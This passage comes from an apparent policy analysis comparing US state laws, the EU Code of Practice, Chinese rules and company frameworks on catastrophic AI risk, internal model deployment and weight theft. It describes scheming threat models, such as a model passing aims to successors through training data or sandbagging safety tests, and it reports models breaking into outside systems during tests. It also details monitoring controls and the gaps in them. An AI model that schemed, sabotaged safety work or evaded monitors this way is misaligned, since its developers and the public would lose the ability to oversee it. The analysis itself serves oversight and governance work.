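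The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* describes the last item only as an aim. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. They report to the board committee, and their findings don't go to the government or the public under any of the four layers. People outside may learn in January that a company has hired an auditor without ever learning what the auditor found.

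The task force may eventually ask for more. It has 120 days from mid-October to work out how the government should handle AI. Gold reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026) that the task force has commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The third area is broad enough to include dangers that the accord leaves out, but the report would not bind any company.

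### California's SB 53

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and it defines the danger much more precisely than any pledge. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must also do one of the following:

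- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The second item probably doesn't cover attacks in which people oversee what the model does. Suppose a criminal group uses a model to attack a regional power grid, and three hundred hospital patients die in the blackout. The deaths would count if the model ran the attack alone, but probably not if members of the group directed it at every step. Most criminals would probably prefer to direct the model this way.

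The act's definition also covers only harm from "a single incident," which leaves out harm that builds up over years, and it excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government.

The act applies to developers that have trained a model, or started to, with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Most of the duties apply only to those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. These larger developers must publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, reduces that risk, uses outside evaluators, protects model weights and manages risks from using its models internally. If the company makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.

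The company must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and outsiders' role in them. It must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most types of reportable incident involve actual harm, and a theft of model weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. One type covers deception by a model, which few laws anywhere make reportable, and does not require anyone to get hurt. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

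The act also protects employees who work on risk and report serious dangers, so the attorney general doesn't have to rely on what the company publishes. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, about 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company subject to these penalties. That amount is trivial for the leading developers, who would probably worry more about the publicity of a state lawsuit.

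### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited a developer from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it, and the final version does not include the prohibition. The amended act applies to the same developers as SB 53, defines catastrophic risk in the same way and has the same core requirement to publish and follow a framework.

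The act requires companies to describe their practices in more detail and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, follows the same model but adds an annual audit. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and the audit fee cannot depend on the findings. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report. Much of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit requirements do not apply until 2028.

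An Illinois audit will be more public than one under the White House accord, and a company that skips it will face a penalty. But the Illinois auditor checks whether the company wrote its framework, followed it and published the required reports. The auditor does not have to judge whether a model is safe, so a company that follows a weak framework could still receive a clean report.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act with the Code of Practice |
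|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits January 2028 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Harms listed | Weapons, autonomous attacks and crimes, loss of control | As California | As California | Weapons, cyber offence, loss of control, manipulation, and others the company identifies |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
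| Outside check | No audit | No audit | Annual audit of procedure | Independent evaluators, with exceptions, and review by the EU's AI Office |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | Similar to California's | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### When a gap in a policy becomes a gap in the law

The three state laws list the harms but set no capability thresholds and prescribe no safeguards. Each company decides and writes down how it will address those harms, and the state's attorney general can then enforce what the company wrote.

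California's SB 53 made two companies consider harms that their own policies had left out or set aside as too small. Anthropic's main policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, but the separate Frontier Compliance Framework that the company wrote for the law in December 2025 does address them. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses the same scale of harm as SB 53, which starts far lower than the scale in the company's older Preparedness Framework.

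The law is much weaker on what a company must do next. To win a case over OpenAI's promise of "appropriate" mitigations, California's attorney general would have to show that the mitigations were not appropriate, by a standard that OpenAI applies itself. The company's firmest promise, to halt development of a model that reaches the Critical threshold, is in its Preparedness Framework, but it uses a newer document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53. OpenAI says the newer document applies the relevant parts of the older one, so a court might decide that the promise to halt is binding too, but this is far from clear. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. That ban could apply to a company that broke such a promise while claiming to keep it, though not to one that openly dropped it.

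A company may also legally weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification. If Anthropic revised its compliance framework as often as its main policy and removed a safeguard, the attorney general could enforce only the revised version.

Legislators had reason to write the laws this way, because state officials have little experience with frontier models and a safeguard prescribed by statute in 2025 might already be out of date. As a result, the laws are good at making companies keep specific promises but do very little about companies that make vague ones. The same mechanism could strengthen the White House accord. A signatory that wrote its accord commitments into its California framework would turn a moral obligation into a legal one, but the accord contains no request that signatories do this.

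The states' laws do not cover harms outside their list. A model's manipulation of millions of voters would not meet the definition of catastrophic risk unless it also led to mass casualties or huge property damage through one of the listed routes.

### Where the EU goes further

The AI Act uses a wider idea of harm. It defines a "systemic risk" as one that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, can spread at scale, and has a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths and does not require the harm to come from one incident. The law presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of California's figure, and it sets no minimum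 revenue.

The Act itself requires developers of these models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. The Code of Practice explains how. Its signatories must always assess four specified risks:

- *chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons*, including help that makes an attack easier for more people or increases its impact
- *loss of control*, when people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
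- *cyber offence*, when a model enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure
- *harmful manipulation*, when a model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

The third of these covers the criminal group that directs its model's every step against the power grid, because the Code applies to attacks that a model enables, even if the model doesn't act alone.

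Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond these four. The Code's examples include major accidents, risks from the concentration of power, and harm to public mental health, economic security or democratic processes. It also lists a tendency to collude with other AI systems among the things that can make a model dangerous. None of the American laws or pledges requires a company to search for unlisted dangers. The weakness of the Code's requirement is that the company decides whether a risk it has considered is systemic. It could discuss the concentration of power, conclude that its model contributes little to it, and owe nothing further on that subject.

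Once a signatory has identified a systemic risk, it must write scenarios for how the harm could happen, which are close to threat models in the sense used here. It then defines measurable tiers of risk and explains which level it would accept. It may go ahead with development, release or use only if it judges the risk acceptable. The company sets the standard, as in the American approach, but here it must also send the EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, a report justifying its decision before it places the model on the EU market. The report covers how the company identified and analysed the risks, what safeguards it added and what part independent evaluators played.

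Manipulation is a good test of whether this matters, because OpenAI dropped it from its Preparedness Framework and later brought it back in its Frontier Governance Framework. The Code seems the most likely reason for its return, since SB 53 does not list manipulation. But the Code calls for measurable tiers for each of the four specified risks, and OpenAI's public summary still has none for manipulation. OpenAI may have given the AI Office more than it published, but if it has not, the Office has good reason to ask why.

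OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral have signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one that deals with catastrophic risk. Meta refused to sign, though the Act still binds it. No major Chinese developer signed when the Code opened for signature in 2025.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and require a company to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion.

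The EU's rules do better on the fifth check than anything in the United States, because these powers let the Commission overrule a company's own assessment. The public learns much less, since signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce a systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive material. The Act does not apply to AI that a government uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and it is less clear how far it covers models that a company keeps in-house.

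### China

China has controlled public AI services more tightly than the United States since 2023, though mostly to address other harms. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services require a provider whose service could influence public opinion to carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. The measures cover politically forbidden content, discrimination, privacy and intellectual property. They do not apply to research and development that a company does not offer to the public in China.

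Catastrophic risks appear in China's official guidance instead. A national standards committee published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025 under the direction of the internet regulator. The framework discusses the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and the possibility that people could lose control of advanced AI. It is not binding and sets no thresholds, so on the coverage test these risks are close to "named only". However, unlike California's attorney general, Chinese officials have a routine way to intervene before a service launches. They could add catastrophic capabilities to the existing assessment without building a new system to enforce the change.

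### American testing before release

US federal officials can also examine some models before release. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. The administration kept the framework confidential, and on 9 September a group of AI policy advocates asked the president to publish it (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The administration was still unwilling to do so in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

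Besides testing models, the federal government has restricted their release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as a de facto licensing system. No state attorney general has comparable power over a release.

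Even so, the coverage test is almost impossible to apply to this framework, because outsiders cannot look up which harms the government tests for, what result would count as a failure, or what a company would then have to do. Only the timing is reasonably clear. Access begins shortly before release, so the framework may do little about dangers that arise inside a company during development. It could be the country's strongest protection against biological weapons or a formality that officials enforce only when they choose to.

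There are good reasons for some secrecy. Publishing a test of whether a model can help design a pathogen might help someone design one, and companies could train their models to pass it. But the government could still publish which harms it tests for and what happens if a model fails, just as OpenAI and Anthropic publish their thresholds for biological weapons without revealing the dangerous details of their tests.

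## Are models that a company uses only internally covered?

The US government's testing framework gives officials access to a model shortly before its release, and many of the companies' own safeguards also have to be in place only by release. But a developer can use a model internally long before then, or never release it. Some commitments do cover internal models, but most of these depend on the developer's own judgement of how dangerous the model is, and outsiders may not know that the model exists.

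### How internal use could lead to a catastrophe

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) sets out this threat model for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. The threat model covers only highly advanced systems with broad abilities. The internal version of such a system may have different safeguards from the public version, wider access to the company's computers, and more sensitive tasks.

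Models used only inside a company often have weaker safeguards than public ones. A public chatbot refuses dangerous requests, and filters screen its output. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reports that researchers inside the company often use "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. Companies accept the risk because the users are employees rather than anonymous customers, and an unrestricted model is more useful for research. Safeguards can also be missing where outsiders would expect them. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's bioweapons filters did not run on its contractors' conversations with its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

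Access is also much wider inside the company. Employees may be able to rewrite the model's standing instructions or connect it to new tools. The model may be able to read the company's private code, start training runs and direct other AI systems with little human oversight.

The most important internal use is AI research. By August 2026 Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable workers in these companies, and Stix and colleagues argue that the first company to automate their work could pull further ahead of its competitors. A company in that position might prefer to use its best model only internally.

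Stix and colleagues describe two ways a model used only inside a company could lead to a catastrophe. In one, the model is scheming, which means that it covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. Suppose the company doesn't know this and has the model prepare training data and safety tests for its successor. The model could pass on its aims through the data, or do poor work on the tests that might reveal them. The successor is more capable and gets more responsibility, while people check less of the work themselves. By the time anyone notices, models with unintended aims may control so much of the company's research and computing power that staff can't easily take it back.

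In the other route, which does not require misalignment, models speed up the company's research, and each generation helps to build a stronger one. The company's capabilities grow very quickly while the public sees only its older products. Governments would have little time to prepare, and the company could gain enough power unnoticed to disrupt democratic institutions.

Internal use can also make a model safer, so a rule that discouraged it could backfire. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave staff limited use of a model built to work alone for long periods. The model took unwanted actions that OpenAI's tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring that follows a whole session instead of single actions, and then restored limited access. If OpenAI had released the model straight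 away, the public would have encountered those failures first. But the method worked because OpenAI limited the model's use and watched it closely, and a company that relies on a model for most of its research may find both difficult.

### What Anthropic promises to publish

The first of these harms, a model that influences its successors, closely matches one named in Anthropic's policy. The policy's main requirement for this danger is that Anthropic publish Risk Reports, so it matters a great deal which models those reports must include.

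Each report covers every model that Anthropic has released. It covers an internal model only if Anthropic has determined that the model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that "significantly exceed" those of models in an earlier report. Because reports appear only every three to six months, Anthropic must also publish an analysis between reports, within 30 days of determining that an internal model's risks significantly exceed those of every model whose risks it has publicly analysed.

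The 30 days run from the determination, not from the first day of use. If Anthropic started using a model on 1 March and made the determination on 20 April, it would have until 20 May to publish, by which time staff would have used the model for 80 days. The policy sets no deadline for the determination and does not require Anthropic to stop using the model in the meantime. If Anthropic decides to use such a model between two reports, the next report must discuss how it made the decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable, which is useful but comes after the fact. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait before a new model works on future AI applies earlier, but it is not part of the policy.

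Anthropic gives no numerical threshold for "significantly exceed" and no list of tests for deciding whether a model does. At a minimum, it counts any model it deploys internally for "large-scale, fully autonomous research." This is the firmest part of the rule, but a company whose staff still approved each experiment could say its research was not fully autonomous.

Several small, unpublished improvements would eventually add up to a significant one, which is a strength of the rule. But each time Anthropic publishes an analysis of a stronger model, the next internal model has to be even more capable to require its own analysis. A company that releases models every few months could always have a somewhat better one in-house without having to publish an analysis of it.

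### Model 2

One example is Model 2, which Anthropic disclosed in its Risk Report of 14 August 2026. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported that the model appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, Anthropic's top-of-the-line model, and that the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it trains without intending to release them, but staff were using it "heavily" for coding, agentic tasks and generating data.

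Whether Model 2's risks significantly exceeded those of earlier models depends on the measure used. The blogger thezvi highlights two in the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*. Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on an index of overall capability, or about a month of progress, which suggests a minor update. But on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 54.8% for the earlier Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. That suggests a considerable jump in the ability that makes internal deployment dangerous. Anthropic described a "noticeable improvement" for internal work, but a smaller one than it had seen between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview earlier in the year.

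Anthropic included Model 2 in the report, and its critics have learned a lot as a result. But it could have decided that a month's progress was not significant. The policy also lets Anthropic include models voluntarily, so readers can't tell from the inclusion alone whether the rule required it. If Anthropic had left Model 2 out, very few outsiders could have objected, because they would not have heard of it.

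The tests that should inform this judgement are also becoming less useful. Anthropic said it was less confident in its August assessment than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models. The problem was already visible in February's Risk Report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's models had become too capable for most of its autonomy tests, and that the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 members of staff. These staff are well placed and may judge the models sensibly, but they work for the company whose obligations depend on the answer, and nobody outside it can repeat the survey.

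### Is the risk as low as Anthropic says?

In February, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as very low. It raised the rating to "low" in August, saying it was less certain after Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The earliest case happened in April 2026 and went unnoticed for roughly three months, according to a letter to Anthropic from the office of US Rep. Casar. Anthropic began reviewing its test records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

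METR examined the new rating in October in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Its best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk in July had been low. But METR attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic also showed METR examples that it withheld from the public version, which led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

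METR agreed with the rating because the models have limited ability, which should worry Anthropic more than a disagreement would have. That protection disappears as models improve, and Anthropic is working hard to improve them. If METR is right, the risk could rise without any safeguard visibly failing, and Anthropic might not notice.

Anthropic deserves credit for the review. Its policy did not require one, because Anthropic did not consider the threshold for automated AI research crossed, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not requested one when the report came out, according to thezvi. METR was therefore able to correct the public's understanding in October largely because Anthropic chose to let it.

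On the coverage test, Anthropic's policy partly covers a misaligned model that influences its successors. It names the harm and requires a report, but Anthropic judges for itself when a report is due, the report may come after the model has been in use for weeks, and an outside check is mostly optional.

Rapid, unseen growth is also partly covered, but less well. The policy lists disruptions to the global balance of power among its reasons for tracking automated research, and all of its planned measures apply once progress doubles in speed or models can replace the research staff. In August, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but not twice as fast. A company could stay below that threshold and still change very quickly. If the effective scale of training normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would grow about 52-fold at 1.8 times the normal speed.

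### What Google and OpenAI require

Google and OpenAI have rules that can apply before a release, and they rely less on publication than Anthropic does.

| Rule | What brings in an internal model | What the company must do | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Risk Reports | Anthropic judges its risks significantly greater than those already analysed in public | Publish an analysis | Within 30 days of that judgement |
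| OpenAI, High in cybersecurity | The model reaches the threshold | Add safeguards against misalignment | Before large-scale internal use |
| OpenAI, Critical in any category | The model reaches the threshold | Halt until it has specified adequate safeguards | During development |
| Google, misalignment | Google cannot rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control | Assess the remaining risk, including from sensitive internal uses, and reduce it if unacceptable | Periodically |
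| Google, misuse | The model reaches a threshold | Add safeguards against misuse | Before external deployment only |

OpenAI's rules are the strongest on timing, but the first is triggered by the wrong ability. A model that is High in AI self-improvement but not in cybersecurity needs only security controls. The two skills may well arrive together, since both depend heavily on coding, but the framework relies on this happening. Google's misalignment rule is broader and explicitly includes internal uses, but it does not specify how often assessments must happen.

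OpenAI has since gone well beyond its written framework. On 7 August 2026, while it was still assessing Astra, it paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Eleven days later OpenAI described new rules for its research computers:

- Any work that runs code written by a model must take place in a more strongly isolated environment.
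- Higher-risk work gets extra barriers between it and the internet, so that one broken barrier does not by itself let a model out.
- Automated monitors must watch all reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) and all testing in which a model at least as capable as OpenAI's earlier Sol uses tools.
- If a monitor signals a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

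OpenAI estimates that monitoring under these rules adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further in principle. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run of this kind, though it treats full safety cases as an aspiration.

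On 18 November, after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI set out controls for three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company now monitors all internal uses that involve tools. Training is offline, and work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. For research work, OpenAI can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

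METR reported in October that it had found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as Astra, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

These controls are the most concrete that any of the three companies has published for internal models. They have observable triggers and definite actions, and they apply while the model is working. Outsiders can check a little more than before, now that OpenAI has let in embedded assessors from four organisations. The weak point is that OpenAI announced the controls as current practice while it rewrites its Preparedness Framework. Until the new version appears, it could relax them without breaking the framework.

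The controls also deal better with some forms of misalignment than with others. The monitors look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. A model that quietly did mediocre work on safety research might do none of these things. Anthropic's August report lists that possibility among eight pathways to catastrophe, alongside tampering with the training data of future models. Isolating the model or being able to stop it quickly would not help much, because it would be where the company wanted it, doing its assigned job. None of the controls limits how fast a company's capabilities can grow, either. For OpenAI, too, both harms are therefore partly covered, with much better protection against a model that escapes than against one that does harm through its work inside the company.

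### Do the laws reach inside the company?

California's SB 53 explicitly requires large developers to address internal use in their frameworks and to send the state quarterly summaries of the risks from that use. They must also report a model that deceives them in a dangerous way, even if it has not been released. So SB 53 partly covers the misaligned model. It does not cover a company's rapid, hidden growth, because that would not in itself kill anyone or destroy property in a single incident.

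The summaries are confidential and do not include the test results they are based on. Kwon and Casper see this as one of three gaps across the American and European rules.

The most basic gap is in which models the laws cover. Some duties in SB 53 depend on whether a company uses a model "extensively", a word the law does not define. California has no register of the developers it regulates. New York's law creates one, so officials there will know which companies to ask, but not which models those companies have. Legislators can easily overlook models used only internally. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025, would have officials evaluate models for scheming and loss of control, but it could be enforced only when a company released a model.

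Kwon and Casper's second gap arises because the rules are written for finished products. A company has reasons to keep a public model stable for its customers, but it can continually retrain an internal model, give it new tools and connect it to other systems, so there is no obvious point at which to reassess it. SB 53 does not define which changes require a new disclosure between reports. The EU's Code of Practice requires a reassessment when a model's capabilities change materially, but lets the developer decide which changes are material.

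The last gap, and probably the hardest to close, is officials' lack of information. When a company releases a model, users complain, researchers test it and competitors study it. Internal use produces none of these signals. Officials would need to know that a dangerous model existed before they could ask the right questions, but often they could learn this only from the answers. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where American inspectors work on site, and with medicine, where companies submit trial plans and results to the regulator before they may sell a drug. SB 53's protection for employees who report dangers helps somewhat, because an employee may be the only person who knows about the model and is willing to talk.

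### The EU's research exemption

It is unclear how far the EU's AI Act covers models that a company uses only internally. The best argument that it covers them is that the Act applies when a company puts an AI system into service for its "own use", not only when it sells one. A general-purpose model comes under the Act when its developer builds it into such a system. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the US and EU and found that in most cases "deploy" could mean more than a public or commercial release. The Code's duty to report serious incidents also applies throughout a model's life.

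However, the Code requires a developer to send the AI Office a detailed report only when it places a model on the EU market. For a purely internal model, the Commission would have to rely mainly on the company's general framework. Anthropic does not plan to release Model 2, so it might never have to send the Commission a detailed report on it. A company that used a model only in its California offices could also argue that it had not put the model into service in the EU.

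Article 2(6) also exempts AI that a company develops and puts into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper consider this exemption narrow, and the word "sole" supports their reading, since a model that writes production code for a commercial chatbot also serves a commercial purpose. But a developer could argue that nearly everything an AI company does in-house is research and development of some kind, including work that ends up in a product. The exemption's boundary matters most for automated AI research, because it is the most dangerous internal use and also the one that most resembles science.

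EU investigations may soon test the limits of the law. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly before the end of the month. Both companies had disclosed break-ins by their models during tests. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026), the Commission had reportedly asked both companies by mid-October how they test and contain their models, and some lawyers argued that a research exemption puts such testing outside the law.

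The lawyers' argument is more plausible for a test than for everyday work, because a company runs a test to learn something about the model. But the hacked organisations were not part of any research, and it would be odd if the exemption protected a developer from questions about harm to them. If the Commission wins, it will establish that it can investigate what happens before a release. If it loses, companies will have a useful precedent, but they would still have to show that it applies beyond tests to a model that writes most of their code.

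## Is the theft of model weights covered?

A company can keep a model off the market, as Anthropic plans to do with Model 2, but someone may still steal its weights. A criminal group or state that stole them could cause the same kind of epidemic or blackout as someone misusing a public model, but the developer could no longer intervene.

The developer's usual remedies, such as screening requests and banning accounts, don't work on a stolen copy because its requests don't pass through the developer's computers. Google notes in its framework that whoever holds the weights may also be able to remove safeguards trained into the model. The developer can't recall the copy, and the thief can make more copies or pass them on.

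Using a stolen model is also far cheaper than training one. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) cited estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so a thief with suitable hardware could generate about 750 words for that amount. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which a leading model had already leaked irretrievably.

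### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and national security officials. It sorted attackers into five groups by their skills and resources, then defined the level of security needed to stop each group.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Where Anthropic or Google asks for it |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Not mentioned |
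| SL2 | Professionals who make opportunistic attacks with moderate effort | Google, with extra measures, for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation; Anthropic recommends something similar for known weapons |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Google, for models that substantially speed up AI progress |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Google, for models that can replace its AI research teams; Anthropic recommends it to the industry for new weapons and automated AI research |
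| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Neither |

SL4 and SL5 differ mainly in how much effort the attacker makes. The leading states can each run more than 100 operations a year that SL4 should stop, but only a handful that require SL5. The defences needed also increase steeply. RAND suggests two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, so that one failure does not expose the weights.

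The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A company's claim to have reached SL4 would therefore need explaining. Google says it follows RAND's goals for each level but not necessarily the measures RAND lists.

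RAND also rated the attackers in 2024, before any model had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Astra has now reached it. A criminal group with such a model might attack more like an intelligence agency, and the measures RAND listed for SL3 might no longer stop it. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them, so it's hard to say which side gains more.

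### What the companies promise

For models that could help amateurs make known weapons, Anthropic promises only to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which include "a number of noteworthy security controls" that its policy doesn't list. ASL-3 is a level on Anthropic's own scale and is not equivalent to RAND's SL3. For the same models, Anthropic recommends that the industry take precautions against opportunistic theft, which is close to RAND's description of SL2.

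In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled spy on the staff. The change extended the exclusion to all insiders working for a state and all other sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the danger from weapons comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a universal jailbreak (one trick that defeats the safeguards for everybody) was more likely to cause than a theft. It also said that few employees could steal the model. For automated AI research, it thought the main danger was sabotage by AI systems inside the company.

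This argument is reasonable for amateurs who want a weapon, since they are unlikely to have an accomplice at an AI company, but it is weaker for theft in general. An insider needs to succeed only once, and a thief who published the weights would give everyone a model without safeguards, which is the outcome Anthropic feared. The argument also dates from a time when models were much less capable. Anthropic now recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for automated AI research, so it evidently thinks theft matters there, although its threshold for such research is higher than it was in 2025.

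Anthropic may well do more than it promises. In October 2024, it published non-binding plans for further controls. Staff would get only temporary access to weights, with a colleague's approval, and decoy weights would help reveal intruders. RAND lists similar measures under SL3.

SL4 is an industry recommendation that Anthropic does not commit to following unilaterally. Its own security plan for automated AI research is a set of "moonshot" projects, launched by April 2026, to find ways of resisting the world's best-resourced attackers. If the projects fail, the policy does not require Anthropic to reach SL4 by other means or to stop training stronger models.

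Google attaches a security level to each of its thresholds for severe harm. For the three kinds of misuse it covers, it recommends "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Google argues that the people who would gain most from a model's help with weapons are unlikely to be able to steal it. It accepts that states might want a model that greatly assists cyberattacks, but thinks stronger security isn't worth the cost, given automated defences and society's ability to adapt. But defenders can adapt more easily if they know about a theft, and developers in the United States rarely have to tell them.

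Google's recommendations for AI research are stricter, but Google says the whole field must adopt SL4. Google may also accept a lower level if it judges that level adequate, for example because other companies apply the same level to similar models. If two developers kept such models at SL2 and both reasoned this way, neither would have to improve. Google's position has some justification, because a company that improves its security alone bears the full cost while its competitors' models remain easy to steal.

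OpenAI also ties security to its thresholds, with controls due before release at High and a halt in development at Critical.

Theft by criminals and ordinary insiders is partly covered under the coverage test. The companies name the danger, tie their protections to thresholds, and put many of those protections in place before release. Coverage is weakest on outside checking, because outsiders can't legally try to steal the weights without the company's permission, whereas any customer can test a public filter.

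### What the laws require before a theft

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires large developers to describe how they protect "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised changes or transfer by anyone inside or outside the company. This probably includes the weights of models that people can use online but not download, although a lawyer could argue that "unreleased" refers to the model rather than the weights. New York's amended RAISE Act uses almost the same words, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Neither law sets a security level, so a company that promised and delivered only SL2 could comply with both.

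The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) goes further by requiring signatories to specify which attackers they intend to stop. These must include at least both insiders and non-state outsiders, and a model that copies itself out of the company counts as an insider. Signatories must also tell the EU's AI Office how their protections achieve this and how far they follow international standards or guidance such as RAND's. They must attach any available reports from outside security reviewers, and justify replacing any of the Code's listed measures with another.

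This could cause difficulty for Anthropic, which has signed the Code but excludes sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 standard. Anthropic might argue that stopping ordinary insiders is enough, or it might promise the AI Office more than its public policy does. The AI Office can ask the company, and it has more information than California's attorney general, who has to start from whatever the company chose to publish. However, the Code does not require every signatory to plan for attacks by nation-states.

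### How secure are the weights now?

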